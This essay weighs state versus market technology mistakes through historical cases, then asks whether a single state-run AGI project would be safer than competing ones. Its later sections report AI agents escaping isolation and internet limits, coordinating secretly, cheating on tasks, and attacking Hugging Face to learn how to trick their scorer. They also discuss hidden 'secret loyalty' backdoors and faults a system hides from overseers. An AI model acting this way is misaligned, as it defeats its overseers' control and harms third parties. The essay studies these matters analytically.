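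Genetics research continued abroad, which helped to end the ban. After James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double-helix structure of DNA in Britain in 1953, even people outside biology could see that Lysenko's ideas were absurd. In 1955 more than 300 Soviet scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to his dominance. He lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as an adviser to Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, and kept the government's support until the party removed Khrushchev in 1964. The mistake lasted 29 years after the evidence from Soviet farms and 11 years after the discovery of the double helix.

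Foreign criticism helped Soviet genetics much less than foreign discoveries did. Geneticists abroad had attacked Lysenko before 1948, but in the early Cold War their support made Stalin suspicious of Soviet geneticists. The letter of 1955 was possible only because Khrushchev had relaxed censorship and repression. Soviet geneticists also got help from physicists, whose own subject had escaped a similar purge because of its military importance. In 1956 and 1957 new genetics laboratories opened inside physics institutes.

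Some research had survived inside the country in disguise. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetics to breed a high-yield wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but told the 1948 conference that he had followed Lysenko's approach.

It is hard to say how much food the country lost because of Lysenko's methods. About six million people died in the famine of 1932–33, but the state's seizure of farms and grain had already badly damaged agriculture, and there were also droughts. The damage to biology is clearer, and it continued after 1964. Lysenko's supporters went on running agricultural colleges, and a tacit ban on criticising him lasted until the mid-1980s.

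Other countries' experience suggests that the ban did more damage than the theory. Japanese researchers, whose government had not banned genetics, also discussed Lysenko's ideas seriously until the mid-1950s, partly because advanced genetics was weak there. Scientists can believe a bad theory for years even where the state doesn't ban competing ones, but they can't stop others from working on a better theory. Among Moscow's allies, Hungarian critics attacked Lysenko's doctrine as early as 1953, whereas it persisted in Romania until the mid-1960s.

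This case is strong evidence that a state can enforce a mistake for decades, but much weaker evidence about governments that try to follow scientific advice, because Stalin's government persecuted people who reported failure. A state that forbids an experiment but lets scientists criticise the ban should learn of a mistake sooner, though it may still be slow to act.

### Reactors that stayed and reactors that closed

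A state can also cause a lasting mistake without forbidding anything. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Most of the world's nuclear power stations now have light-water reactors, a design that spread from American submarines and uses ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons.

The economist Robin Cowan explained the change in a 1990 study, *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*. Engineers and builders learn from each plant, so a widely used design gets better and cheaper. The Navy's money had given light-water reactors a long lead by the time a civilian market appeared, and they were entrenched before other designs were ready.

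Suppose the cost of a nuclear plant falls by 10 per cent each time the number built to that design doubles. The first light-water plant costs 100, and the first plant of a better design costs 90. If the Navy has already paid for 16 light-water plants, the sixteenth costs about 66. The better design would reach that cost with its eighth plant, but no electricity company wants to pay for the first seven, so they all sensibly choose the worse design.

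It is less certain that light water was the worse choice. Cowan reports that people considered it inferior to other technologies, but nobody can know how well another technology would have performed after sixty years of improvement. If choosing light water was a mistake, the mistake has lasted since the 1960s. Canada built heavy-water reactors and Britain built gas-cooled ones for decades, but these did not displace light water elsewhere, so keeping a rejected technology in use does not guarantee that others will return to it.

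Private companies shared in this mistake, since many of them bought the reactors. Public opposition may also have made the mistake harder to correct. Nielsen suggests that opponents of nuclear power made some kinds of reactor too expensive to develop, which stopped or delayed them without a legal ban, and that engineers have therefore explored far fewer designs than they might have.

Germany's government intervened much more directly. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it began a series of decisions that became known as the nuclear moratorium. The seven oldest German reactors shut for what was meant to be three months. *A new energy era begins* explains that these reactors dated from the 1970s and had lower safety standards than later plants, and that some resembled the older reactors at Fukushima.

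The government asked one commission to review the reactors' safety and another to consider the ethics of nuclear power. The Ethics Commission (2011) recommended withdrawal because less risky alternatives existed. According to the environment ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, it also accepted that Fukushima might have changed how people saw the risks without changing the risks themselves. Parliament passed a phase-out by a large majority on 30 June. The seven reactors never restarted, and the last German plant closed in 2023.

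Some people cite this case against a pause in AI development because a three-month pause became permanent, but the pause restored a phase-out that Germany had already planned. BASE, the German agency responsible for nuclear waste, notes that the 2011 law cancelled an extension of the reactors' lifetimes dating only from December 2010 and returned to limits set in 2002. The public strongly supported the phase-out at the time.

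People still disagree about whether the phase-out was a mistake. Germany closed reactors while still burning coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, but supporters value removing a small chance of a very large accident. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts told the government that a restart would be technically feasible and sensible, as World Nuclear News reported in *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Experts again called for a change of policy in November, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026).

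Germany's nuclear phase-out would be expensive to reverse, but it has not deprived the world of the technology. Other countries kept their reactors, so the knowledge of how to build and run them survived. Germany could buy that knowledge back more easily than it could rebuild the plants it has dismantled.

### Restrictions that leaked or ended

American limits on embryo research had a much smaller effect, because they applied only to federal money. In 1998, two years after Congress passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment, researchers in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells with private funding. Sandberg recounts that a new policy in 2001 allowed federal money for research on 61 existing lines of these cells. California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, and in 2009 the federal government also began to fund work on newer lines.

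The amendment probably still delayed some treatments, since private donors and state governments did not replace all the missing money. But it is not clearly a mistake that outlasted the evidence against it, because many of its supporters believed that destroying embryos was wrong whatever the medical benefits, and experiments can't refute that belief.

Other parts of a government can also correct a national decision. Taylor (2007), in *Political Decentralization and Technological Innovation*, gives the example of American AIDS research in the 1980s. Powerful interest groups used their influence on the federal executive to slow the research, but Congress and some state and city governments supported it anyway, and its supporters could also press their case in the courts.

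Restrictions on recreational drugs have been harder to escape because governments enforce them almost everywhere. Sandberg finds that the restrictions drastically reduced scientific research into the drugs' uses, while production and consumption remained widespread. Smugglers and illegal chemists kept inventing new methods. Scientists have recently returned to studying psychedelic drugs as attitudes have changed.

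Restrictions on psychedelics are perhaps the best example of what critics of enforcement fear. They were aimed at a harmful use, but they discouraged the development of possible treatments for decades, and no large country was without them. How much was lost depends on how well psychedelic treatments turn out to work.

Several research moratoriums ended fairly quickly. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms), and the suspension lasted only seven months. The NIH issued strict safety guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them from 1979, after the accidents people had feared did not happen. The scientists had chosen to stop, so their moratorium is not evidence of how readily a government would lift a compulsory one.

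In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop their riskier recombinant DNA experiments for three months. It extended the halt while a panel of residents studied the subject, then allowed the work under local safety rules in early 1977. Laboratories in other cities could continue throughout.

In October 2014 the American government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. At first the pause also stopped work on adapting the MERS virus to mice, which researchers needed to test treatments. Within a few months the NIH exempted several projects, including some of the mouse work. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals.

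The pause did block protective research by mistake, which fits Tabarrok's argument, but officials corrected the clearest errors within months because researchers could explain the problem and ask for an exemption. It is much harder to say whether the government should have lifted the whole pause, because no one can observe the laboratory accidents that the pause may have prevented. A government can also reimpose a moratorium after lifting it, as President Trump did in May 2025 when he ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

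### Lead, refrigerants and airliners

Some private mistakes have lasted longer than any of these state restrictions. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because a lead compound made engines run more smoothly. The following year, workers at plants making the additive fell ill with lead poisoning and several died. Sales stopped for a time, then resumed after a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found in 1926 that there was no good reason for a ban.

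Evidence against lead accumulated slowly, partly because the industry paid for most American research on it for the next forty years. The government began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, about 72 years after the first deaths. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in 2021. By then several generations of children had breathed in lead, which damages the brain.

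Thousands of companies and millions of drivers chose separately, yet nearly all of them made the same mistake of adopting leaded petrol. Drivers got smoother engines, while much of the harm fell on other people and appeared years later. Safer ways to improve fuel, such as adding alcohol, were always available, but few customers had a reason to demand them. Governments eventually corrected the mistake, though they had missed a chance to prevent it in 1926.

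Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous if it leaks. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were a safer replacement, and Nielsen cites the switch as a case where the market worked well to reduce risk. But CFCs also destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. Two chemists warned of this in 1974, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and governments agreed in 1987 on a treaty to limit them worldwide.

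The correction of CFCs took 13 years, much less than that of leaded petrol. Some shoppers stopped buying aerosol sprays containing CFCs before any ban, but no household could protect the ozone above it by giving up its refrigerator. The market had removed a danger from people's kitchens, but it gave buyers and manufacturers little incentive to protect the atmosphere.

Both cases fit Nielsen's point that markets mostly correct dangers that customers can see and bear themselves. Nielsen calls this a "safety loop" and adds that it may also fail when nobody can establish a right to compensation for the harm. It works less well for cars than for airliners, because people pay much less attention to car crashes, while airliner incidents get wide coverage even when nobody dies.

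The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, is Nielsen's example of the loop working well. One Comet broke up near Calcutta in May 1953, and investigators blamed a storm. After another fell into the Mediterranean in January 1954, the airline stopped flying them, but it resumed in March without knowing the cause. A third broke up in April. The British government then withdrew permission for the aircraft to carry passengers.

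Engineers at a government laboratory put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, imitating thousands of flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Other manufacturers used this result when designing their own jets, and the Comet never recovered its lead.

The flights ended less than a year after the first break-up. Passengers' fear gave every manufacturer a strong motive to find a solution, but it was a state that stopped the flights and found the cause. The case is therefore better evidence that visible danger leads to quick correction than that markets correct mistakes quickly on their own.

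### Comparing the cases

| Case | Main harm | Time from evidence to correction | Who corrected it | Who kept the alternative alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics | Ruined careers and lost research; damage to farming | 29 years | Soviet leaders, under pressure from scientists | Geneticists abroad, and a few at home |
| Light-water reactors | Possibly worse reactors | No correction in about 60 years | Nobody | Canada and Britain |
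| German nuclear phase-out | Disputed; more coal burning | No correction since 2011 | Nobody so far | Other countries |
| US limits on embryo research | Probably delayed treatments | Disputed on moral grounds | Private funders and states, in part | The same funders, and other countries |
| US gain-of-function pause | Delayed some protective work | Months for some projects; three years for the rest | The same government | Laboratories without US federal money |
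| Leaded petrol | Brain damage and other illness | 72 years in the US | Governments | Makers of other fuels |
| CFCs | Damage to the ozone layer | 13 years to a treaty | Governments | Makers of other refrigerants and sprays |
| Comet | Passengers' deaths | Under a year | Government and manufacturers | Rival manufacturers |

These delays are rough estimates, because it is often debatable when the evidence became good enough. For example, if the delay for leaded petrol were counted from the strong evidence of the 1960s instead of the deaths of 1924, it would fall to about thirty years, almost the same as for Soviet genetics.

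On either date, the cases don't support a simple claim that states' mistakes last longer. Mistakes seem to end sooner when the people harmed know about the harm and can act on it. Airlines and passengers could refuse to fly in a Comet, and virologists could apply for an exemption. A child breathing lead couldn't recognise the harm or act on it, and a Soviet geneticist who complained after 1948 risked dismissal or worse.

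State and market mistakes differ more in how they end than in how long they last. Governments had to end the use of leaded petrol and CFCs because one careful company could not stop the rest. Ending mistaken bans mostly required someone outside the ban's reach, such as a foreign geneticist or a private donor. The state's power to bind everyone is therefore useful for correcting market mistakes but dangerous when the state itself is wrong.

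In almost every case, another country or funder was free to continue the rejected work, so there is little historical evidence of how long a mistake would last if it were enforced worldwide. The restrictions on drug research came closest to worldwide enforcement, and they discouraged research for decades even though governments allowed a few exceptions.

### What famous cases leave out

Two often-cited bans may be poor examples of long-lasting state mistakes about technology: China's sea bans, which began under the Ming dynasty in 1371 and supposedly lasted until 1727, and an Ottoman ban on printing that supposedly ended in the same year. Sandberg regards the content, length and effect of both as highly debatable. The Chinese measures were meant to control pirates and rebels, were linked to the politics of tribute and trade, and varied greatly in strictness. There is little evidence for a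 comprehensive Ottoman ban, and the story may come more from Europeans trying to explain why the empire seemed backward.

Writers who already believe that central control causes stagnation have a motive to repeat such stories. Even if the stories are accurate, the famous cases are a biased sample, because long mistakes do more damage and people write more about them. Suppose states and companies each make 100 mistakes. Ten of the states' mistakes and one of the companies' last 30 years, and the rest last one year. The average mistake then lasts 3.9 years for states and about 1.3 years for companies. If historians remember only the 30-year mistakes, both averages will appear to be 30 years.

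Blocked remedies are also much harder to notice than harmful products. Doctors can count people with lead poisoning, but not the patients whom an uninvented drug would have saved. This makes both state bans and private neglect look less harmful than they are, since a remedy that every company ignored is as hard to notice as one that a state banned. The benefits of successful bans are hard to notice too, because the disasters they prevent never happen.

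A fair comparison would need a list of decisions, including the dull ones, drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. No such list seems to exist for restrictions on research. Comparisons between countries avoid some of these problems, but they measure something slightly different.

### Do decentralised countries innovate more?

*State structure, technological leadership and the maintenance of hegemony* (Drezner, 2001) compares two contests for technological leadership, one between Britain and Germany in the late nineteenth century and the other between Japan and the United States in the late twentieth. In both, the country with the more centralised government, Britain and then Japan, faltered after early successes.

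Drezner argues that centralised states are more likely to make policy errors, and that regional and local governments can't reverse them. He concludes that a country needs a decentralised state to *stay* at the technological frontier. This is close to the argument against enforcement, with regions in place of independent laboratories.

Taylor points out that two contests are too few to establish a general rule. France, Sweden, Israel and Finland are centralised but innovate at or near the frontier, while Australia, Austria and India are decentralised and have not matched Germany or the United States. "Centralised" here refers only to how a country divides political power. Victorian Britain was governed largely from London, but its government directed very little industrial research, so its decline is weak evidence about what happens when a state chooses technologies.

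Taylor tested the idea using data from about 70 countries between 1975 and 1995. He measured innovation by patents and scientific papers, both weighted by how often they were cited, and by high-technology exports. He compared these with several measures of decentralisation, allowing for differences in wealth, development and democracy, and found that decentralised countries were no more innovative than centralised ones.

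The simpler comparisons gave the same impression. Taylor compared five of the most decentralised rich democracies with five of the most centralised, and the gap in patents per person was always below 10 per cent and changed direction several times. Spain decentralised throughout the period, but its relative rate of innovation hardly changed. Among the countries that changed most, only Taiwan and South Korea had large increases in both decentralisation and innovation.

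These results are a serious problem for Drezner's theory but a smaller one for critics of state-enforced development, because a centralised country such as Finland can let its scientists choose their own projects, and a federal one can ban an experiment nationwide. Taylor also measured how much countries invented, not how long their mistakes lasted or whether their inventions made anyone safer. The data still count against the idea that spreading political power among regions is enough to sustain neglected research.

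Theory also gives a reason to doubt that decentralisation encourages experiments. People have assumed that it does since 1932, when the American judge Louis Brandeis suggested that states in a federation could act as laboratories for new policies. In *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, Cai and Treisman (2007) modelled how elections affect such experiments and found that centralised democracies usually experiment more than is best for society. Their model shows that a central government can try more than one approach, although it is about policies, not technologies.

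### Catching up and moving ahead

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that central control suits a country that is catching up with technologies others have already developed. Planners know what to build and can check their progress against foreign factories. This might explain why centralised countries sometimes do well. At the frontier, however, nobody knows what will work, so a country needs many separate experiments.

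The Soviet Union grew quickly at first and launched the first satellite, and the prominent American economist Paul Samuelson predicted that it would overtake the United States. It then failed to take advantage of the computer, though Frey says it did not lack scientific talent. Khrushchev tried to create a Soviet Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, but government officials directed all the work there. In California's Silicon Valley, engineers moved between companies that were trying different things at the same time.

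The Soviet economy had many other problems, so we can't tell from its stagnation how much damage central control of research did on its own. Frey looks for the same pattern elsewhere. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving how companies made things. Japan then fell behind as software became more important. French planners also did well with predictable technologies but could not forecast accurately once computers began to change industry quickly.

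Frey and Drezner both use Japan as an example, so their arguments are not fully independent evidence. Japan is also an awkward example of state control, because Frey blames its problems mainly on close ties between large companies and on weak competition rules, which kept newcomers out. The US government used competition law to make IBM sell software separately from its computers and to break up the telephone company AT&T, so the variety that Frey admires in American computing came partly from state intervention.

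Frey worries that both China and the United States are now concentrating control over AI, China through the party and the United States through a few large companies. He argues that larger models alone won't produce breakthroughs, but the test scores he cites are out of date. His historical argument doesn't depend on those scores, but it is about how to get more innovation, and people who want to slow a dangerous technology may not mind if a state is bad at advancing it.

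It matters if the state is equally bad at finding remedies, and Frey's distinction suggests that this depends on the remedy. A government may be very good at manufacturing a known vaccine, since that resembles catching up. But if nobody yet knows what kind of vaccine would work, finding one is frontier research, which Frey thinks central control does worst. A government that had forbidden everyone else to look would have to rely on its own research.

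## Would one state-run AI project be safer than several competing ones?

A government would depend on its own research in this way if it merged the leading Western AI companies into one project and barred anyone else in the West from building equally advanced systems. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every intellectual task.

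A state can own or license AI companies without merging them. It can hold shares in several companies that go on competing. It can also require a licence to train or release the most powerful models, and grant one to any company that meets the conditions. A merger removes the competing teams by design, so it comes closest to the situation critics of enforcement fear, in which a mistake leaves nobody free to work on the remedy.

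### What a merger would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, compares one project with several. The most obvious benefit of merging is that Western companies would stop racing each other. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to hurry and spend less time on safety work.

Forethought thinks the benefit of a single project in reducing racing may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and a government could slow a race between companies by regulating them. Competition also sometimes improves safety. It gives companies a motive to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

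Merging American AI companies into one state-run project could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling all the companies' computing power might extend the lead, and a longer lead would give the project more time to slow down if its systems became dangerous. For example, if a merger extended the lead from six months to twelve, the project could pause for almost a year without falling behind. But if China responded with its own merger and gained eight months, the American lead would shrink to four months, which is shorter than before the mergers.

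Merging could also slow the American project through bureaucracy, fewer new ideas, or Chinese retaliation such as a blockade of Taiwan. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to order a pause even with a comfortable lead.

Merging the projects seems at first to reduce the risk of theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. If five companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 41 per cent. A single project would have less to defend and could use the government's best security, so its risk might be far lower.

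However, a single project would be a more attractive target, and attackers might strike before its defences were ready. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies. If that cut each company's risk of theft to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10 per cent. Forethought expects a merger to help more against weaker attackers than against China, which has the most resources and the strongest motive to steal from a single project.

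A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. It would be harder to discover that its staff had given a model a "secret loyalty", a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and it would probably work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to take permanent control of the country.

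Rules might limit this danger. For example, Congress could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a project with enormous power could ignore them. Competition would constrain companies even without such rules, because a company that stopped selling good products would lose customers to its competitors.

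### What the verdict depends on

Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. But Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that merging would be good.

People who favour a merger could reply that it might be possible to secure one project but not several. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several, but admits it has no special expertise in security.

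They could also reply that an AI takeover is a greater danger than people abusing AI. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of takeover by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, which would be equally bad. The merger would then reduce the total risk only if the risk of takeover were above 15 per cent. At 5 per cent, it would remove one point and add three, while at 50 per cent it would remove ten and add three. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many people in the field do, which may partly explain their verdict.

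But a high estimate of takeover risk justifies a merger only if merging would reduce that risk. Forethought suspects that a merger would do little to reduce it, because China would race harder. If a merger instead raised the risk by a fifth, the people most worried about takeover would have the strongest reason to oppose it.

It is also unclear whether regulating several companies would work. If it wouldn't, the alternative to a merger is an unregulated race, and merging looks better. But the same government would have to run the merged project, and officials who can't write sensible rules for five companies may also be unable to design a project with proper checks on its power. Forethought concludes that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement probably matters more than the number of projects.

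Several projects could survive rising costs if the market is large enough, although some people think costs will leave only one and make the question pointless. If developing AGI costs each company $100 billion and the total revenue is $250 billion, two companies that split the revenue equally can each make a $25 billion profit. A company might still pull far ahead by using AI to automate its research. Forethought suggests that the government could then make the leader sell cheap access to its models, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one.

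### Who would look for the faults?

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, makes a more direct version of the missing-remedy argument. In it, Kokotajlo predicted that the first AGI would by default remain secret for some months while its developers used it to build still more powerful systems. He guessed that companies already waited about three to nine months to announce new capabilities. Leaders of an AGI project would want to wait longer, he argued, because publicity might anger the public, spur competitors to move faster or lead the government to order a stop.

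Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that this group believes is safe. Some faults make a system try to hide them, and a single one could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions.

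The dangerous technology here is the model, and the protective research is finding and correcting its faults. Much of that research requires access to the model, so a developer can prevent it without banning it, by keeping the model secret.

The number of people looking for faults in a model could matter a lot. If each researcher had an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular fault, 30 researchers would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding it between them, and 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance. Kokotajlo thinks openness would bring in 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower. The benefit would be smaller if outsiders had less access than employees or all used the same methods. Even if someone found a fault, the same small group would still decide what to do about it. Kokotajlo accepts this, but thinks a wider public discussion would inform the group's decisions better.

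He used to think openness was dangerous because it would encourage a race. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that competitors would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would learn the main facts by spying. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from Congress but not from Soviet spies. The comparison is weaker for competing American companies, which probably can't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the United States.

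Kokotajlo argues against secrecy in private companies as well as states. He expects even a private AGI project to tell the White House what it is doing. If an employee later revealed the project's problems, a president who had known nothing might shut it down, but one who had approved it would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor. So the case against a state-run project depends on whether a state would be more secretive than competing companies.

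### Would a state let outsiders in?

Kokotajlo doubts that the White House would consult many outside experts about a secret project, because each would add to the risk of a leak. Before the first atomic test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued and concluded that the test was safe. They were right, but scientists outside the project had no chance to check their work. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to face decisions of similar importance and to rely less on calculation and more on speculation.

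Others expect public control to make AI more open. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that publicly run laboratories could be transparent and answer to the public instead of to shareholders. They cite existing public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. But these laboratories do not make the world's leading models, so their governments lose little by being open. A government that had merged its AI companies to stay ahead of China would have much more reason to keep their work secret.

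The best security argument for a merger is therefore also a reason to expect fewer people to look for faults. The conflict is only partial, because outsiders can study a model without having its weights. Kokotajlo proposes that developers give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally. Developers would also publish their best internal test results and their reasons for believing the systems safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public. A state project could do all this, though competitors and criminals would learn some things sooner.

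Competing companies give some outsiders access, but on terms the companies set. A break-in by one company's AI agents in July 2026 gave a detailed example.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents, copies of the models that carry out tasks on their own, were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

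*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had quickly worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but wrongly believed an automated scorer would check their methods. They joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

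OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not know this until a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

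OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had already observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Their repairs happened to wipe it, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

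Supporters of a single project can argue that each company running such tests adds another chance of an accident, and that this accident harmed a company that had no say in the tests. Competition had not produced a company careful enough to avoid the problem, either. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had described similar incidents, and that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. This pattern looks like a correlated error, since the companies train and test their agents in similar ways.

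However, a merged project would probably have run similar tests, and it might have been worse at passing on the warning from May. Secret projects usually divide their staff into groups that know little about each other's work, and here the people who had seen the danger were already not the ones who could have acted on it.

Hugging Face's response to the attack is better evidence for having several suppliers of AI. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own computers. It helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

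Tabarrok had warned that imprecise rules against a danger can also block its remedy, as the filters did. The defenders could work around the filters only because someone else had chosen differently. The example is a limited argument against a merger, because private companies had imposed the filters and a Western merger would not have removed the Chinese model. Attackers can also download such models. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures, and advised other defenders to have a suitable model ready in advance.

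### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, to investigate. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but invited them back and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps.

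The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for their analysis. OpenAI also decided what they could investigate. They could examine the agents' behaviour up to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) noted in a separate summary that they could not examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. These excluded topics are the ones that would show whether the company was to blame.

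OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. They admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They nevertheless stand by their findings, and thought OpenAI had been very forthcoming.

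The investigation shows that a company in a competitive industry will sometimes let outsiders study a serious failure in detail. It is weak evidence that competition makes companies open, because OpenAI could have refused and had already publicly admitted responsibility. METR wants companies to systematically record such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

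A government could make this compulsory without owning or merging the projects. The government laboratory that investigated the Comet crashes was examining a private manufacturer's aircraft. If a government ran the only AI project, it would have to investigate itself. It could create an independent inspectorate, but the inspectors would depend on the same government for their access and their jobs.

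### Public ownership without a merger

American politicians in 2026 argued mostly about ownership. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax in shares into a public fund, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

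The bill would leave the companies separate, but it could make them behave more alike. According to Bernie Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and use them to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the members from a list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Shareholders usually elect directors and don't choose research projects, so the commission's influence might be indirect. Still, if its members wrongly thought some line of safety research worthless, they could discourage it at every large AI company at once. Universities and companies below the sales threshold could continue the work, which they might not be able to do under a merger.

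Republicans have also shown interest in public ownership, more for profit than for control. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that the federal government already owns shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms. In early June President Trump spoke favourably of making the public "a partner" in AI companies. OpenAI then suggested giving the government 5 per cent of its shares if other AI companies did the same. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would.

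A shareholding gives the government a financial reason to overlook danger. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observes that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have its own interest in whether to limit a model's release. The conflict grows with the size of the stake. Sanders's office values the proposed fund at $7 trillion, so a safety measure that reduced share prices by a tenth would cost the fund $700 billion on paper, compared with $70 billion for a 5 per cent stake in the same companies. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the fund would pay people an annual dividend of about $1,000 each, and voters might not want to lose it.

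Several critics object to any government stake. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, calls full ownership "hard" nationalisation and shareholdings or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and rejects both. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. This is close to the argument for many independent funders, and it is much stronger against a merger than against a 5 per cent stake whose owner never votes. Thierer would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

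David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, is more worried about political control. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) quotes his warning of "corporate-government fusion" and of a government AI that could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and watch citizens on a vast scale. Forethought had similar fears about a single project. A government might gain some of this power through contracts and informal pressure without owning shares, so rejecting public ownership would not remove the danger.

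The legal scholar Somin (2026) adds in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that taking half of the companies' stock would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. Paying for the stock would avoid this objection but make the plan extremely expensive.

Some writers want the state to go much further than Sanders does. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to a few wealthy owners. He points out that outsiders can't see into the companies, so they can't tell whether the companies' own researchers warn of human extinction sincerely or to attract investors. Outsiders need to know this, but nationalisation would help only if the government told them more than the companies do.

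Schneier and Sanders propose nationalisation only if OpenAI and Anthropic fail financially. The companies' researchers would work in national laboratories, while local or regional public utilities would run the data centres. Other companies could continue operating, and employees who disliked civil-service pay could join them. The plan would bring two important developers into public ownership without creating a single Western project, so competitors could still notice the state's mistakes.

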